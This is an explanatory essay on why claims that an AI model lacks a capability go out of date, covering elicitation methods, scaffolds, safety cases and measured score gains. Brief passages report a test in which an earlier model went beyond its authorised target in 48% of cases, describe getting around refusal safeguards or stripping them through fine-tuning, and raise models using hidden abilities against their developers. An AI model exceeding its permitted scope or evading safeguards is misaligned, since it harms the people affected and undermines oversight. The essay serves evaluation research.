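# Why claims that an AI model lacks a capability go out of date faster than demonstrations of capability

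## How an AI model's capabilities are tested

A capability test measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Testers give the model a series of tasks and score its output. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests to compare models, to judge whether a model suits a job, and to check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. People take a success as evidence that the model can do a task and a failure as evidence that it cannot. Conclusions about what a model cannot do tend to go out of date sooner, sometimes without any change to the model itself.

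### The model and its weights

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms automatically adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it performs better. The first stage, pre-training, runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics.

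A model's weights are a very large file of numbers that does not change after training unless someone trains the model again. A copy of that file is still the same model two years later. A fixed model is one set of trained weights that does not change between the tests being compared.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer passes an input through the weights and produces an output in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The output depends on the input as well as the weights, so the same model can answer a vague question wrongly and a careful one correctly. Whoever runs the model also decides how long it may work, what information it sees and which other programs it can use. Scores can therefore change a lot even when the weights stay the same. Two providers may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the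 weights at lower precision, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and the European Union.

A model is one part of the product that contains it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers often keep training the models in their products after release, so the weights may change while the product's name stays the same.

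### What happens in a test

Testers first decide which ability they want to measure, then choose tasks that stand for it. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring. One benchmark, ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a player has to explore each game, infer the goal and the rules, and plan a route to the end.

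A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To play a game or repair software, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. In ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold describes the state of the game to the model as text, passes the model's move to the game, and repeats the cycle.

Testers also limit a model's inference compute, which is the computation it uses while working on a task, because every call to the model costs money. They often measure this compute in tokens. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a set of ARC-AGI-3 games cost ARC Prize about $26,000.

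The number of attempts also affects the score, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Some testers report the average success rate over all attempts. Others use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its expected score is 5% on the average but about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) on pass@10. The average is the better guide to how far a user can rely on the model, while pass@k comes closer to showing what the model can do at all.

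The last step is scoring, which a program can do for some tasks by checking the answer against a key. For open-ended tasks, testers often use a second language model as a judge, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. ARC-AGI-3 counts the model's moves and compares the total with the number human players needed.

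A score therefore depends on both the model and the testers' choices, such as the prompts and scaffold they use. How far they should standardise those choices depends on what they want to know. They can compare two models by giving both the same prompts and scaffold, but to learn what one model can do, they have to fit the set-up to that model, because its performance with an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

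### Ways of getting more out of a model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, lists the common methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

The simplest method is prompting, in which the tester changes only the wording of the instructions. For example, a tester might tell the model to split a long problem into smaller steps before it answers.

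Tools such as a command line, a programming language or an internet connection give the model ways to act. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A better scaffold can raise a model's score even when it adds no tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting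 them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect on Astra, whose best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning and summarised long conversations.

More inference compute lets a model work for longer. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and users can often set how much of this they do. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on the highest. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its result on "low", so more reasoning did not always raise the score. In the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting,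 which left little room for improvement from extra reasoning. How much one elicitation method helps can depend heavily on which others are already in use.

Testers can also let the model produce several answers and choose among them. A programmer might ask for ten versions of a function and keep the one that passes the most checks. This differs from pass@k, which gives credit if any attempt is correct, because a person or program has to recognise the good answer. In a related method, several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

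Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model that has to read scans. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Unlike prompts, tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the weights, so scores from before and after it come from different versions of the model. It still counts as elicitation, because people who have the weights can use it to bring out abilities that the original model showed weakly or not at all.

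The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But careless elicitation can overstate a model's capability. A tester who tries fifty prompts on the same twenty questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network's remedy is to divide the tasks into separate sets: a handful for first experiments, most of the rest for tuning, and typically 20% to 30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement.

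Testers do not all use the same methods. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Two published scores for the same model may therefore reflect very different amounts of effort by the testers.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do when it has the choice. Testers measure a capability by trying to get the best performance they can from the model. They measure a propensity by putting the model in a situation and counting how often it behaves in a certain way.

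OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a propensity test in which staff gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are the company's own figures for one test. Astra's result shows how it behaved in those situations and is not evidence that it lacks the skill to break into an unauthorised target.

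The difference also matters when interpreting failures. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score zero on a test of weapons knowledge because it declined to answer. To measure the capability, testers need a version without these safeguards or a way around them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record whether the safeguards were on.

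### Testing for what users may add later

For an ordinary product, testing under ordinary conditions may be enough. A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters should test it on letters, with the prompts and software its staff will use. Tests for dangerous capabilities must account for people who will try much harder than a typical user and can keep trying long after the testers have finished.

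People who use a model after it has been tested bring different skills and resources. Some know the subject well enough to tell good answers from bad ones, while others have the engineering skill to build scaffolds or the money to run many copies of the model at once. They can also use methods developed after the test. If the developer has published the weights, users can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it. For these reasons, one developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides that the resources spent on elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". This means testers should estimate what the attackers they worry about could achieve, even if the testers had a smaller budget.

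*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that a bad actor may put much more effort into misusing a model than its developer did. The paper calls it naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model because the developer's own staff could not do so, even in simulation.

### Safety cases

Test results matter most when someone has to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four components:

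- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means, for example a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths
- arguments that the system meets the objectives
- evidence for those arguments, such as test results
- a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds, including who will have access to the system and for how long the conclusions are good.

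The burden lies with the developer, since reviewers are to treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

An inability argument is the part of a safety case meant to show that the system is too weak to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. The developer works out what a person would need from the model to cause the harm, sets a capability threshold, translates it into a score on a set of tests, and runs the tests. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that no special protection is necessary. Shah and colleagues describe this as the typical use of such tests at Google DeepMind, and Buhl and colleagues found the same reasoning implicit in the safety policies that AI companies had published by 2024.

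Developers have thus relied largely on models' failures in tests to justify doing without further safeguards. This had begun to change by 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could do so.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a harmless example of how a claim that a model lacks a capability can fail. In one game, according to OpenAI, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two changed settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. A tester who had watched a model finish the first level and stall on the second could have recorded, from that single run, that it can solve level one and that it cannot solve level two. A new scaffold could overturn the statement about level two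 while the statement about level one remained true.

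## Why one success proves more than many failures

The claim that a model cannot solve level two of a game covers every prompt, scaffold and budget that someone might use, while the claim that it can solve level one requires only one set-up that worked. This is most of the reason the first claim goes out of date faster.

### The argument

Suppose testers want to know whether a fixed model can score at least 40% on a set of programming tasks. A method here means a complete way of running the model, including its prompt, tools, scaffold and inference compute. A demonstration is a valid, recorded success under stated conditions, in this case a score of 40% or more. An inability claim is the claim that no method available to a stated group of people gets the model to that level. If M stands for the set of available methods, s(m) for the score with method m, and T for the threshold, they have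 these forms:

- Demonstration: at least one method m in M gives s(m) ≥ T.
- Inability claim: every method m in M gives s(m) < T.

Logicians call a statement that something exists "existential" and a statement about every member of a set "universal". Here each statement is the exact denial of the other, so one must be true and the other false. The evidence that testers need is nevertheless very different, for these reasons:

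1. One valid score at or above T establishes that a suitable method exists, however many other methods have fallen short.
2. One score below T establishes only that this particular method falls short.
3. An inability claim covers every method available to the group, and testers have normally tried a small part of them.
4. The untried methods may include one that works.
5. People keep inventing methods, so a claim about next year covers some that nobody can test today.

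Logic determines what a single score shows, but how many methods remain untried and how quickly new ones arrive are facts that vary from case to case. If only six methods existed and testers had tried all six, six failures would prove the claim that the model lacks the capability. If the developer had deleted every copy of the weights, methods invented later could not affect that claim.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success shows a model can do at least that much, but failures don't set an upper bound on its capability. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

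### The measured lower bound

The measured lower bound is the best valid score that anyone has recorded for a fixed model so far. If testers have tried n methods and obtained the scores s₁ to sₙ, the bound is

L(n) = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

When they try one more method, the new bound is the larger of the old bound and the new score:

L(n + 1) = max(L(n), s(n + 1)) ≥ L(n).

The bound therefore cannot fall as long as testers only add methods and the old scores remain valid. The table shows four successive tests of one model against the 40% threshold.

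| Method | Score | Measured lower bound | Standing of the inability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12% | 12% | Stands, with 28 points to spare |
| Prompt and tools | 31% | 31% | Stands, with 9 points to spare |
| A different scaffold | 27% | 31% | Stands, and one more method has failed |
| The same scaffold with more inference compute | 44% | 44% | False |

The 27% result did not lower the bound, since anyone could still use the method that had produced 31%. A reader who saw only the latest score might have thought that the model had become weaker. The 44% result refuted the claim that the model could not reach this threshold, and a hundred later scores of 20% would not revive it. The earlier tests had failed to refute the claim, but they had not proved it.

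A risk assessor wants to know the reachable capability, R, which is the best score that any method available to the stated group at the stated time could obtain. The inability claim is true exactly when R is below T. If the tested methods are all available to the group, L cannot exceed R. The difference, R − L, is the elicitation gap. After the third test, the inability claim was true if the gap was smaller than 9 points and false otherwise. Testers cannot calculate the gap because they do not know R.

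A model's publicly reachable capability can fall, unlike the measured lower bound. A provider may withdraw the model or stop offering fine-tuning, so the public can no longer use some methods. The old record still shows what the model did, but it may overstate what an outsider could do with it now.

The bound also depends on valid scores. If someone discovers that the model had seen the answers before the 44% run, the testers must discard that score and the bound returns to 31%. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a test. A test is sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Testers can trust a success if the test is sound, but to trust a failure they need the test to be complete, because an incomplete test can reject a correct answer. Even a test with both properties can't show whether the model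 would succeed with methods the testers haven't tried.

### Missed methods and new methods

When a higher score overturns a claim that a model can't do something, the method behind the score may have existed when the claim was made, or someone may have invented it since. A table of scores doesn't show which, so it can't show whether the claim was ever true.

Suppose a company announced in January that no publicly available method could get its model to 40%, and in June an outsider got the same model to 44%. If the outsider used a scaffold that had been public since the previous autumn, the model's reachable capability was already at least 44% in January. So the company's claim was false from the start, and a more thorough search could have shown this.

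The outsider may instead have invented a new kind of scaffold in May. If the best method available in January would have given 35%, the claim was true in January and became false in May, when reachable capability rose from 35% to 44%. A more thorough search of existing methods in January would not have reached 44%. If the company made a mistake, it was assuming that a claim about January still held in June.

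Better testing helps the company find existing methods that it missed. For methods invented after the test, the company can only date its claim, allow a margin for later improvement, or test again. Reachable capability can also rise without a new invention. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, a small firm may be able to afford a method that only a government could afford before. The firm's reachable capability then rises, even though the government's stays the same.

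Prompts make it harder to say when a method became available. Anyone could have typed any sentence in January, including one that nobody thought of until June. If every possible prompt counts as available, any success with a new prompt shows that the old claim was always false. If only prompts already in use count, an attacker could make the claim obsolete with an afternoon's thought. A more useful definition includes any method that someone could find with a stated amount of time, skill and money. A slightly reworded instruction would then count, but a technique that depends on two years of later research would not.

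OpenAI attributed its improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol to enabling two settings, which suggests that an existing method had been overlooked rather than a new one discovered.

### How the wording determines the lifespan

A failed test result does not go out of date if the tester describes it narrowly enough. "This model scored 12% with this scaffold on this date" will be as true in ten years as any report of a success. But it can go out of date once someone shortens it to "this model cannot do the task". The table shows how each broader version of the claim can be wrong in more ways.

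| Wording | What could overturn it |
|---|---|
| The model scored 12% with scaffold A on 3 March | An error in the test or the record |
| No method public on 3 March gets the model to 40% | A suitable method from before that date that the testers missed |
| No method available to small criminal groups this year gets the model to 40% | A missed method, a new method, or an old one that becomes affordable |
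| The model cannot reach 40% | Any method that anyone ever finds |

A claim based on a success can also go beyond the evidence. A tester who sees a model solve one problem may conclude that it solves such problems reliably, which is a claim about many future runs. A few failures are enough to put that in doubt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that scores 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but they warn that real tasks do not come from standard sets. One success therefore outweighs many failures only as evidence that some method works. A single failure is enough to disprove the claim that a method always works, however many times it has succeeded.

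Testers also need to decide what they mean by a capability. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining the term. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical definition, by Harding and Sharadin, under which a system is capable of something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that standard, one correct answer in a thousand attempts does not show a capability.

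A single success doesn't show that a model is reliable, but testers can include reliability in the threshold they set. For example, to show that a model solves at least 40% of tasks on its first attempt, they need many runs with enough successes among them. One method that reaches the required rate is then enough to prove the capability, however many other methods fall short.

A percentage also applies only to a particular set of tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes performance on a test from the underlying ability that produces it. If a tester replaces half the problems with harder ones, the score changes, but a good measure of the ability should not. A tester can safely say that a model scored 44% on one set, but saying that it can program at the level of a junior engineer requires a further argument connecting the test to the job. This is so even though the broader claim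 also describes a success.

### From ravens to language models

The logical point is much older than modern AI. Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934) uses it to explain how observations bear on scientific laws. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement, and no number of black ravens proves it, because nobody can inspect every raven at every place and time. A single white raven refutes it and also proves the existential statement "there are white ravens", which no failed search could disprove.

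Popper also observes that a law of nature works like a prohibition. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. An inability claim has the same form: there is no available method by which this model reaches the threshold. For Popper, such a claim is scientifically respectable because an observation could refute it. He accepted universal claims but thought scientists should keep trying to overturn them.

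Even a demonstration can be disputed. According to Popper, nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, since someone can always say that the experimental results "are not reliable". He therefore asks for effects that other people can test. This gives AI testers a reason to keep the full record of a successful run, so that others can check it and repeat the method. An anonymous report that a model once solved a task is a weak demonstration.

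Popper treats universal statements about a limited collection separately. One example is that nobody now alive is taller than eight feet, which someone could in principle check by measuring everyone. A claim about three named scaffolds on five settings is of this kind, and testers can settle it with fifteen tests, apart from chance variation between runs. Most inability claims cover a collection that, even where it is finite, is far too large to test in full.

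In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra discusses a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every input would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could sample only a negligible fraction of the inputs and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

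Testing an AI model for a capability reverses the roles that success and failure have in software testing. One wrong answer shows a programmer that the program has a bug, while one successful method shows an AI tester that the model can reach the threshold. In both cases, a single observation is enough to prove that something exists. Dijkstra's circuit had one fixed job and a fixed list of inputs, but an AI tester searches through a growing list of prompts, tools and scaffolds.

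Dijkstra's "never" is slightly too strong even for programs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with few enough inputs can pass a test on every one of them, which proves it correct. Dijkstra himself limited his argument to mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. His solution was to reason about the structure of the program, and to write programs whose structure made such reasoning possible. Capability tests usually treat the model as a black box, so his argument applies to them.

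The writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in the summer of 2020, while experimenting with GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to selected users. He reminded other users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate text. A participant quoted the remark on 18 July in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Branwen added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

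Other users were reaching the same view. The blog post *GPT-3*, also from July 2020, compares story openings from four slightly different prompts, each run five times, and reports that small changes in wording could radically change their quality. The post concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

These were the impressions of enthusiastic users. Branwen's impression is not a measured success rate, so it is weak evidence of how often the same persistence would have worked on other people's tasks. A success also doesn't always prove knowledge, because a model that guesses will answer about half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user who rewrites a prompt thirty times may end up putting the answer into it. Branwen's rule holds for successes that luck and the user's help can't explain.

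Failures are still some evidence, even though they cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is missing, but they allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they were better than attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. Such evaluators still could not put an upper bound on everything the model could do, but they would have evidence about what a particular group of people could get from it. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators are better than attackers at this, and they think it nearly impossible to be once attackers have the model's weights.

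They also warn that this narrower claim, about what people can do with a model, does not cover what the model might do on its own against its developers' wishes. A model acting that way might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

### Whose success is it?

A demonstration depends on the whole set-up, and the model's share of the work can vary. Three cases test how far a success can be credited to the model.

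Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned copy's score cannot raise the measured lower bound on the original model's capability. The score does matter for claims about what people can obtain from the original. If the developer has published the weights, fine-tuning is one of the methods available to a criminal group that can afford it. A careful record includes both the best score with the original weights and the best score that someone starting from those weights has reached.

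This cannot apply to unlimited fine-tuning. With enough data and computation, someone could overwrite the original weights almost completely and end up with a new model of the same size, to which the original contributed little. Giving the same training to a weaker model that is already public provides a useful comparison. If that model reaches the same score, the extra danger comes from the training data, not the model under test.

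Giving a model a reference library adds information without changing its weights. A model may fail a chemistry test from memory and pass it with a shelf of textbooks. *From Grind to Grasp* defines capability as the targets that a system can reach within given limits on work and input, and treats a helpful change to the input, within those limits, as assistance. The tests with and without books set different limits on the input, so their results do not contradict each other, and neither shows the "real" capability in general. An examiner who wants to know what the weights contain should take the books away, but someone assessing a risk from people with internet access should leave them in, because those people will have them too.

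How the model uses the library also matters. The test measures search and copying if the books contain the exact answer, but the model contributes more if it has to combine methods from several books. Barnett and Thiergart note that models can learn from material in their input, which they call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn the missing skills from what it reads, and testers who examine only the components, without such material, could miss this.

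The hardest case is when a powerful model writes a scaffold program that lets a much weaker model pass the test. The weaker model's weights have not changed, so the score counts towards its lower bound with that scaffold. But the scaffold might be a general procedure for planning and checking work, or it might contain the solution and leave the weaker model to fill in a few words. The tester can find out which by replacing the weaker model with a still weaker one, or with a simple program. If the score hardly changes, the success was mostly due to the scaffold. ARC Prize credits a result to the model and its tools jointly, which is sensible here.

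An attacker who has a stronger model may still use a weaker one, because the stronger model may refuse dangerous requests while the weaker one has published weights and no working safeguards. The attacker also may not need access to the stronger model at all, only a copy of the scaffold it wrote. The release of a new model can therefore increase what people can get an old one to do, and make a once-true claim of inability false.

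### Drawing out a capability and creating one

When a fine-tuned copy of a model does better than the original, the training may have drawn out an ability the model already had, or it may have added a new one. Li and Liu (2026) propose a way to distinguish the two in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Their argument is theoretical, not experimental.

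Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can teach it something new if the examples come from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones, may only make an existing behaviour more common. Li and Liu therefore reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning draws out abilities a model already has while reinforcement learning discovers new ones.

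Li and Liu ask what a model could practically produce before a given round of training. They use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can produce with a finite budget for sampling, searching and training. The budget has to be finite because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond it, so with no limit the model could already do almost anything. Training is elicitation if it makes accessible behaviours more or less frequent, and creation if it brings new ones within reach.

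The mathematics shows how large an improvement can be without any creation. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward (not the reachable capability above) and β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise gives the answer a new probability

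q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same shape as one that physicists use for the energy of a system, hence the authors' name for their approach, the free-energy perspective.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, the formula gives a success rate of about 13%. With β = 0.1, it gives about 96%. On an ordinary test, the model would seem to have acquired a new skill. But 3,000 samples from the original model would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one correct answer. If p(y) is exactly zero, q(y) is also zero, whatever the reward.

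Li and Liu describe four situations:

- In a "basin", the model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it steadier.
- In a "tail", the behaviour is rare but appears if someone samples often enough, as in the example above.
- Behind a "barrier", the model has to get through a series of unlikely steps, and ordinary sampling almost never completes them.
- An "unsupported" behaviour is out of reach for the current model, budget and training process, and needs new information or a different way of learning.

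A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a twenty-step task about once in a million attempts if one error ruins the result. Adding a checker that recognises a correct step and lets the model retry a failed one turns a task that was hopeless in practice into a routine one, without changing the model's weights. The model then needs an average of only forty attempts at single steps.

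Li and Liu hold that search, tools and outside information can expand what a model can reach, and so can contribute to creation, but the AI Security Institute counts tools and scaffolds as elicitation. The disagreement is mostly about words. Li and Liu want to explain where an improvement came from, while a tester for dangerous capabilities wants to know how well the model can perform in an attacker's hands. For the tester, a fine-tuned copy that reaches the threshold refutes a claim that the model couldn't reach it even with fine-tuning, whether the training drew out the skill or created it.

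Li and Liu's boundary between creation and elicitation also depends on how many attempts a tester can run. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts is within reach of a tester who can run ten million, but not of one who can run only a thousand. The same training would count as elicitation for the first tester and creation for the second. Li and Liu accept that accessible support is relative in this way, and say that no single procedure measures it. Their distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to check after an improvement than for classifying every improvement as creation or elicitation.

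One way to check whether training created a behaviour is to sample the original model much more heavily. If the behaviour appears, a group with that sampling budget and a way to recognise a correct answer could have obtained it before the training, so a claim that the group could not was false from the start. If it does not appear, the training may have created the capability, or the behaviour may be too rare for that number of samples to reveal.

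## How far the scores of unchanged models have risen

Testing a fixed model with more methods can raise its best recorded score but never lower it, and the size of the increase has to be measured. Published gains range from almost nothing to a factor of twenty. Some come from new prompts, scaffolds or computing budgets alone, while others also involve further training.

### Early gains from prompts, tools and training

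One of the first large gains came from rewording the prompt. Language models had often failed at problems with several steps when they had to answer immediately. In 2022, researchers found that the same models, with the same weights, did much better if the prompt encouraged them to work "step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains by estimating how much more training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the new method, and a model without the method would need training compute C′ to match it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For chain-of-thought prompting, the gain was more than 9 on many benchmarks, but the method used about ten times as much inference compute.

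Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. These figures cover both techniques that change a model's weights and techniques that do not. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt does not change the weights, and it had a gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, though less elsewhere. Toolformer does change the weights. Its developers took a small model and trained it further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The further training took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

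Davidson and colleagues compared scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures are informative as a group. A large gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training models on human examples and preferences, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

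A security benchmark soon produced a low score because of the test's design. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of finding and exploiting flaws in programs. Meta's researchers concluded from the scores that language models had some way to go before they did well on it. But the test had required models to answer without reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran some of the same models in a scaffold called Naptime, which let them reason, use tools and have their answers checked automatically. On one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, with no change to its weights.

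That twentyfold rise compares one attempt in the old set-up with the best of ten in the new one. When Glazunov and Brand allowed one attempt in each, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.71, and with twenty attempts in each it rose from 0.20 to 1.00. Extra attempts therefore explain little of the improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, barely improved, scoring 0.19 with twenty attempts in the old set-up and 0.21 in the new one. Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such a scaffold well. The prompt also partly explains the smaller models' low scores. Adding one sentence that explained the goal raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

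GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on another set of tests, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the problems had a much easier solution than the designers had intended. On a corrected version, the model scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for twenty attempts without the scaffold.

These results refuted the claim that the models of the time could not do well on the benchmark, but not the broader prediction by Meta's researchers that such models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence in practice. Glazunov and Brand themselves wrote that substantial progress was still needed before the tools would matter in security researchers' daily work.

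### GPT-4 before and after further training

In a 2024 study, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, separated the effect of a developer's training from the effect of later improvements. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. The tasks included solving programming puzzles, repairing misconfigured servers, answering questions that required web research, and roughly estimating unknown quantities. METR chose moderately difficult tasks to reveal differences between agents, meaning models in scaffolds that let them take one action after another. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

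METR first tested GPT-4's base model, the version straight from pre-training, in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. It solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points) in the same scaffold. The gain was about as large as the difference METR found between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Nearly all of the gain comes from new weights, so it isn't a rise in the score of an unchanged model, though it is relevant to what a thief could get from the base model.

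METR then kept the June 2023 weights and altered how the model was used. It changed the format of the messages, added tools for editing files, browsing and reading images, and had the unchanged model propose eight possible actions at every step. A second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The score rose from 30% to 38%, again give or take 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The changes may have had no effect or may have raised the score by more than 8 points.

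METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once the developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The study is the best early evidence against assuming that every model with a low score could score much higher. But METR had tried only some of the known methods, lacked full access to the weights, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The gains it measured might also be overstated, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had kept some groups of tasks only after a trial agent had solved at least one of them.

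Two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. ReAct is a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. A tester who had used only these two would have recorded a lower bound well below what the model could reach with a few lines of simpler code.

METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they reached the token limit, so more tokens would not have helped them. This was usual for models of the period. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In tests of cyber skills, that began to change with models released around November 2025.

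### What larger computing budgets add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much further recent models get when they can work for longer. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and three from OpenAI, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model's weights stayed the same, and so did the scaffold, a simple version of ReAct.

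A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be essentially the same.

The researchers ran each model on every task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the system confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer. With feedback, it told the model whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

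McFadyen and colleagues present the results as a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used a given number of tokens. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the run ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. The curve for that run is

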